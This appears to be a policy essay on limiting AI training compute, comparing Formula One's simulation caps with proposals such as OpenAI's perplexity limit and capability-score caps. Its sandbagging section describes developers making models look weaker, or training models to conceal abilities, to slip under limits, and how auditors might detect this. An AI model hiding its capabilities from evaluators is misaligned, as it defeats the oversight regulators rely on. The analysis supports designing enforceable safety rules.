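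Teams now try to get more out of each clock cycle instead. According to AMD, which has a commercial interest in the claim, Mercedes gained 20 percent by changing to a newer AMD processor, compared with its usual improvements of 1 or 2 percent. Autosport also reported that the testing limits and the cap on team spending had led teams to analyse their choice of chips in depth.

Several current rules look like responses to this kind of ingenuity. A team may not declare a clock speed below the manufacturer's standard, a rule the FIA says is meant to stop deliberate underclocking. It may use only hardware that every other team can buy, which rules out another exclusive chip. It must run the simulations on conventional processors, at least until rules for graphics chips arrive in 2028.

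The count still has gaps, some of them deliberate. The limit covers only the program that solves the flow equations, so preparing the simulation and using machine learning on the results don't count. Teams may also run simulations outside the limit to improve their methods, provided they use a standard shape that the FIA supplies to everyone or one of their own that is more than 30 months old. The equivalent for AI would be to cap the compute used for the final product and exempt some of the research into algorithms. The FIA also revises the limits periodically as simulation methods advance, much as a regulator would have to lower a raw cap on training compute.

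In 2021, Formula One separated its limits on wind tunnels and CFD, allowed more computing, and capped each team's total spending, starting at $145 million a year. The price of the computers counts towards that cap. A team can still spend money to get more out of its computing allowance, but it then has less for everything else. None of the proposals for capping AI training includes a comparable limit on research spending, so companies could put the money they save on training operations into salaries and experiments.

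The other change in 2021 gave weaker teams larger allowances. The last-placed team got 25 percent more than the champion that year and 64 percent more the next. Under the FIA's 2026 rules, the leading team may use 70 percent of the standard amount and the tenth-placed team 115 percent, with equal steps in between. Allowances depend on the previous season's final standings for the first half of the year and on the current standings for the second half.

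This is a partial handicap, and the FIA can apply it without measuring how efficient each team's simulations are. An AI regulator could similarly rank developers by the capability of their models and give the top one fewer operations. Allowing the top developer 70 operations for every 115 allowed to the lowest-ranked one would roughly cancel an efficiency ratio of 1.6, slightly more than the low estimate for the gap between similar companies. With a ratio of 3, the top developer would still have 1.8 times as much effective compute as the lowest-ranked one.

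The ranking would have to be based on models trained under the cap, because the top developer before then may be the one with the most chips. If that developer lagged in algorithmic efficiency, it would still get the smallest allowance, and the handicap would widen the algorithmic leader's advantage.

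## Measuring and enforcing a cap on effective compute

A regulator that limits effective compute needs more information than a ranking of developers like Formula One's ranking of teams. It can estimate the number of operations before training and count them during training, but it has to infer algorithmic efficiency, either from the developer's methods before the run or from the model afterwards.

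A regulator can estimate effective compute early by examining the developer's training methods, but this requires seeing closely guarded secrets and extrapolating from small models. Testing the finished model gives better evidence, but only once there is a model that somebody could steal or misuse.

### Testing a method in small runs

A regulator could have each developer train a series of small models with the method it plans to use at full size. Extending the small models' loss curve to the planned run and comparing it with the reference curve would give an estimate of the developer's efficiency at full size. The regulator could convert that estimate into a limit on raw operations, which an auditor or cloud provider could enforce by counting the operations used.

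Extrapolating from tests to the full run magnifies small errors. If the largest test uses a hundredth of the full run's compute and the fitted exponent is 2 percent too low, the method will be about 10 percent more efficient at full size than the regulator thinks. Such an error would be easy to make, since the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a modern and an early Transformer differ by only about 4 percent. A method that helps only in very large runs would cause a bigger error.

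A developer could also leave a new architecture or a better dataset out of the tests and then use it in the full run. Auditors would have to check that the code and data in the full run match those tested, and decide which of the many adjustments engineers make during a long run amount to a new method. The tests also don't cover post-training.

Statistics on published models avoid some of this. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new data points on model performance to estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted a high quantile instead of an average, so the curve follows the best models at each level of compute. A regulator could use such a curve to find how many operations are needed to reach a forbidden score, without seeing anyone's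 methods. But every developer would then get the same allowance, which is a raw cap based on the best known practice. A developer with a better unpublished method would still exceed the intended level.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit log-perplexity

The most prominent proposal for an effective cap came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" rather than on a count of operations. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains the proposal, along with figures that companies normally keep secret.

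Regulators can use a model's loss to enforce a cap on effective pretraining compute because, once a rule fixes the reference method and the test text, the cap corresponds to a single loss. More chips, better algorithms and better data all lower the loss, and the measurement does not depend on which of them a developer used.

Pachocki argues from experience rather than loss curves. In his account, pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw them out. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. The table gives the values OpenAI published in the post's text, plus one from Microsoft.

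| Model | Log-perplexity | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | About level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" |

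If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76. The values are low partly because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than prose. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

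Under the proposal, developers would stop at an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he named neither the first limit nor a starting date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and suggests that the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitoring, but it also gives no number. The first limit would presumably lie above 0.68 to 0.70, the range where OpenAI expects new capabilities, but this is a guess.

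A practical advantage is that auditors could measure the loss repeatedly during training and stop a run that approached the limit. They would need to leave a margin because the loss usually drops quickly towards the end of a run, when developers shrink the adjustments to the model's parameters.

### How much compute a drop in loss represents

OpenAI concedes that nobody knows the irreducible loss of its test text. A regulator can enforce a limit on loss without this number, but needs it to judge how far apart successive limits are in effective compute. The next table shows how much effective pretraining compute would have to grow to achieve each of two drops in loss. It uses the exponent of the Chinchilla curve, which describes general text and may not fit code.

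| Assumed irreducible loss | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.3 | 6.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.6 | 74-fold | 21-fold |

The step from 0.76 to 0.70 might therefore take a few months of ordinary progress or more than a year. OpenAI also says that close to the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity correspond to larger gains in intelligence. If limits were spaced equally on the loss scale, each would allow a larger jump in effective compute than the one before.

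Measurement errors grow in the same way. With an irreducible loss of 0.5, a model whose loss is only 0.005 below a limit of 0.70 has 18 percent more effective compute than the limit allows. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its published graph could be an artefact of the measurement. A larger test set would easily reduce the random error, but it would not correct for text that favoured one developer.

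### Comparing loss between companies

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A token that covers more characters is harder to predict, so equally good models with different tokenizers can have different losses. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures in its own graph correct for that.

Microsoft could compare MAI-2 with OpenAI's models directly because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. For other companies he suggested reporting bits per byte, which spreads the loss over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

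bits per byte = L / (n·ln 2)

where n is the average number of bytes in a token. If MAI-2's tokens averaged four bytes, an invented figure, its 0.819 would equal 0.295 bits per byte. With tokens of five bytes, an equally good model would have a loss of 1.02 per token. Under a limit on loss per token, then, a developer could gain a good deal of room just by switching to longer tokens. Under a limit on bits per byte it could not.

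A regulator that measures loss in bits per byte must still choose the test text. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of its comparison because, given what they trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general ability. Under a cap, developers could create this mismatch on purpose. A company close to the legal limit wants a high measured loss, so it could hold back most of its code until after the measurement and train on it later. A regulator would need broad and secret test text, preferably newer than any developer's training data, and would have to measure again after every later stage of pretraining.

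Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, because a model can become better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. OpenAI accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, but argues that the measure is useful because lower perplexity has repeatedly brought new abilities.

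### Gains that perplexity misses

The most damaging objection to a cap is that post-training can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close together. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would not have prevented most of the company's progress until late 2025, including its reasoning models.

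Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains part of this. OpenAI was under pressure to release a competitive model quickly, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model instead of starting from the larger GPT-4.5. A perplexity limit would give every developer a similar reason to shift effort to post-training, and the developer with the best post-training would have the advantage.

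OpenAI lists this weakness but replies that pretraining produces the abilities nobody predicted, while later training brings out abilities that are already there. Its example is the model at 0.76, which began solving open mathematical problems after earlier models had failed for more than a year. The example is striking, but it comes from one company whose chips, data and post-training were all improving at the time, so the lower perplexity may not have been the cause. Even if it was, a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care what the finished product can do, regardless of which stage of training produced the ability.

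### Limiting a capability score

An alternative is to test the finished model's capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, supplemented by private benchmarks that companies cannot prepare for, perhaps focused on risky skills such as automating AI research. A limit on such a score would cover post-training, distillation and everything else that a loss curve leaves out.

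The score measures effective compute less precisely than a loss does. With the slopes estimated from Llama models, a two-point error on the index corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 2 in effective compute, which is as large as the efficiency gap between companies of similar standing. Two developers that both score at the limit could therefore differ substantially in effective compute.

The score also depends on the tools and computing time that the examiner allows for each question. The rule would have to fix both, but a customer with a larger budget could later get more out of the same model. Adding a benchmark can also shift old scores, because the index estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model just below the limit could then move above it even though no one had changed it.

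Timing is the larger difference. Auditors can measure loss at any point in a run, but they cannot tell how a model will perform after post-training until the developer has done some. By then, a developer that has exceeded the limit already has the model on its computers, and its staff can start using it for research. Auditors would have to test internal models, not just those on sale.

The AI Futures Project also describes limiting how models are used instead of how they are trained. Companies could build stronger models, but only models below a certain score could help with AI research. It prefers a simpler version in which a model must be at least nine months old before it can help. A model's age is much easier to establish than its capability, and the rule requires no estimate of efficiency. But the leading company could still train and sell a better model than its rival, so the rule slows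 the feedback from AI to AI research without making the race more equal.

### Positions in early December 2026

Microsoft supported OpenAI's disclosure and promised to share its own pretraining progress on a common test set. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the idea. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. These are reactions to a blog post, and METR does not appear to have endorsed a particular limit.

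Anthropic has published no comparable figures. It has indicated that it prefers to evaluate capabilities but has not named a metric for a common limit. It may also be unable to say much now, because it listed on the stock market on 19 November and the customary quiet period runs until 14 December.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead outlines a law built on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and pacing in general. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

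Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work. The same criticism would apply to a perplexity limit if each company measured its own models. Embedded evaluators could address it if they were allowed to see the measurements and say publicly whether the company kept to the limit.

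### What a false report is worth

Suppose the regulator enforces the effective cap of 40 in the all-pay example by giving each developer its own allowance of operations. The prize V is 100 and the efficiency ratio is 2. The leader could turn its even chance into a near-certain win by reporting slightly less than its true efficiency. Its expected payoff would rise from 30 to nearly 80, a gain of about V/2.

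The laggard has the same incentive. It would get 10 on average by reporting honestly and almost 60 by understating its figures slightly. A developer that expects its rival to understate therefore has to do the same or lose.

Deterring such understatement takes either good detection or a large fine. If the winner kept the prize even when caught, and auditors caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed five times the value of the prize. If being caught meant losing the prize, the chance of detection would have to be above one half. Both conditions look hard to meet, partly because a very small understatement is hard to tell from honest error.

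The problem is much milder when luck helps decide the winner. In a lottery contest with an effective cap of 20, a leader that reports its efficiency honestly has an expected payoff of 40. Its best strategy is to claim no efficiency advantage, which doubles its allowance from 10 operations to 20 and raises its expected payoff to 46.7. Understating its efficiency by 1 percent adds less than 0.2. The leader is therefore tempted to tell a large lie, which auditors are more likely to notice.

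Allowances based on efficiency also reduce the reward for disclosing a discovery. Suppose the leader in the all-pay example finds a method that doubles its efficiency again. If it tells the regulator, its allowance falls from 20 operations to 10, it still wins half the time, and its payoff rises from 30 to 40 because training is cheaper. If it hides the discovery, it can beat the laggard with just over 10 operations, for an expected payoff of nearly 90.

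A developer that hides a discovery also can't publish it, since publication would give the regulator evidence of it. Developers might also time their research around the audits, waiting to test promising methods until the regulator has set the next allowance.

### Sandbagging and trade secrets

If a cap limits loss or a capability score, developers don't need to report their efficiency. But a developer near the limit still gains by making its model look worse, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, it could make the model's predictions overconfident, which raises the loss and is easy to reverse later. An auditor with access to the model can correct for this by rescaling the predictions before measuring the loss.

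Hidden abilities are harder to find, but the AI Futures Project considers sandbagging on capability tests likely to be detectable. Auditors could fine-tune a model on the tested tasks, which should bring out abilities it had been trained to conceal. They could also use AI systems to search the company's research records for such training. These methods require access to the model's parameters and the company's internal records, so a regulator that can only query the finished product could not use either.

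What the auditors must see differs greatly between the three approaches:

- To test a method in small runs, they need the training code and data, which are the source of the leader's advantage.
- To check a loss, they need the model and a secret test set, but can ignore how the developer achieved the result.
- A capability test requires access to the model and enough help from the developer to get its best performance.

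Even a single loss figure is sensitive. OpenAI acknowledges that publishing its own gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A regulator could keep the figures confidential and announce only whether each company had complied, but rivals would then have to trust the regulator, and that trust would be hard to establish between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, and secure areas of a chip that can certify which program ran. These could eventually show that a model had a certain loss without exposing the model, but not that the company had submitted its best model for testing.

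### Effective compute as a trigger for tests

Developers' own safety policies have already used effective compute to decide when to test a model, but not to limit training. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's policy of the same year called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also wanted tests after every three months of fine-tuning, because post-training can improve a model with very little additional compute.

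If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a fourfold increase takes about six months and a twofold increase about three. If a raw cap froze compute and algorithms improved threefold a year, the fourfold increase would take 15 months and the twofold increase 7.6.

The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 revision ties testing to new frontier releases and to internal systems that substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind promised regular tests in its own 2025 revision, and Anthropic rewrote its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports in February 2026. Reasoning models probably contributed to the change, since they became much more capable without a matching rise in pretraining compute.

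### Combining raw and effective limits

A regulator could use a raw cap to limit the damage when its measure of efficiency fails. Suppose again that the leader is twice as efficient as the laggard and has the budget for 100 operations. The next table shows the highest effective compute the leader can reach under different rules, first if it is honest and then if it deceives the auditors about its efficiency or its loss.

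| Rule | Honest leader | Leader that deceives the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cap of 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Allowances based on efficiency, effective cap of 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loss limit equal to 40 units | 40 | 200 |
| The same loss limit with a raw cap of 40 | 40 | 80 |

If the regulator sets only a loss limit, a leader that successfully deceives it can use its whole budget. Adding a raw cap of 40 more than halves what the leader can gain by cheating, without further restricting the laggard, which needs exactly 40 operations to reach the loss limit. A lower raw cap would hold the laggard below the level that the leader may reach.

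A regulator could also release operations in stages. Each developer would train up to a first allowance, auditors would measure the model's loss and capability, and the developer would get more operations only if the model was safely below the limit. With measurements at every stage, the regulator would never have to predict efficiency far in advance.

The size of the stages affects each developer's chance of winning the race. Suppose the limit is 10^25 units of effective compute, the leader is three times as efficient as the laggard, and each may use 3 × 10^24 operations in the first stage. Each later stage raises the total by half, and nobody may begin a stage that would end above the limit. The leader reaches 9 × 10^24 units in the first stage and has to stop there. The laggard gets two more stages and stops at about 6.8 × 10^24. In a lottery weighted by effective compute, the leader would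 win 57 percent of the time, though with other numbers the laggard might stop closer to the limit and have the better chance. With stages of 10 percent, the leader's chance would be about 51 percent, but the laggard would have to pass a check a dozen times.

The AI Futures Project's plan combines the two kinds of measure for the industry as a whole. The government would raise or lower the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and safety research, based on measured capabilities. Because every company would face the same shares, no company could gain a larger allowance than its rivals by understating its efficiency, though the companies would still gain collectively from appearing to progress slowly.

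Equal shares preserve the leader's algorithmic advantage, but they give a government little room to favour or punish a particular company. Setting a separate allowance for each developer would create the risk of such treatment, because an official who can adjust a company's measured efficiency can also decide how large a model it may train.
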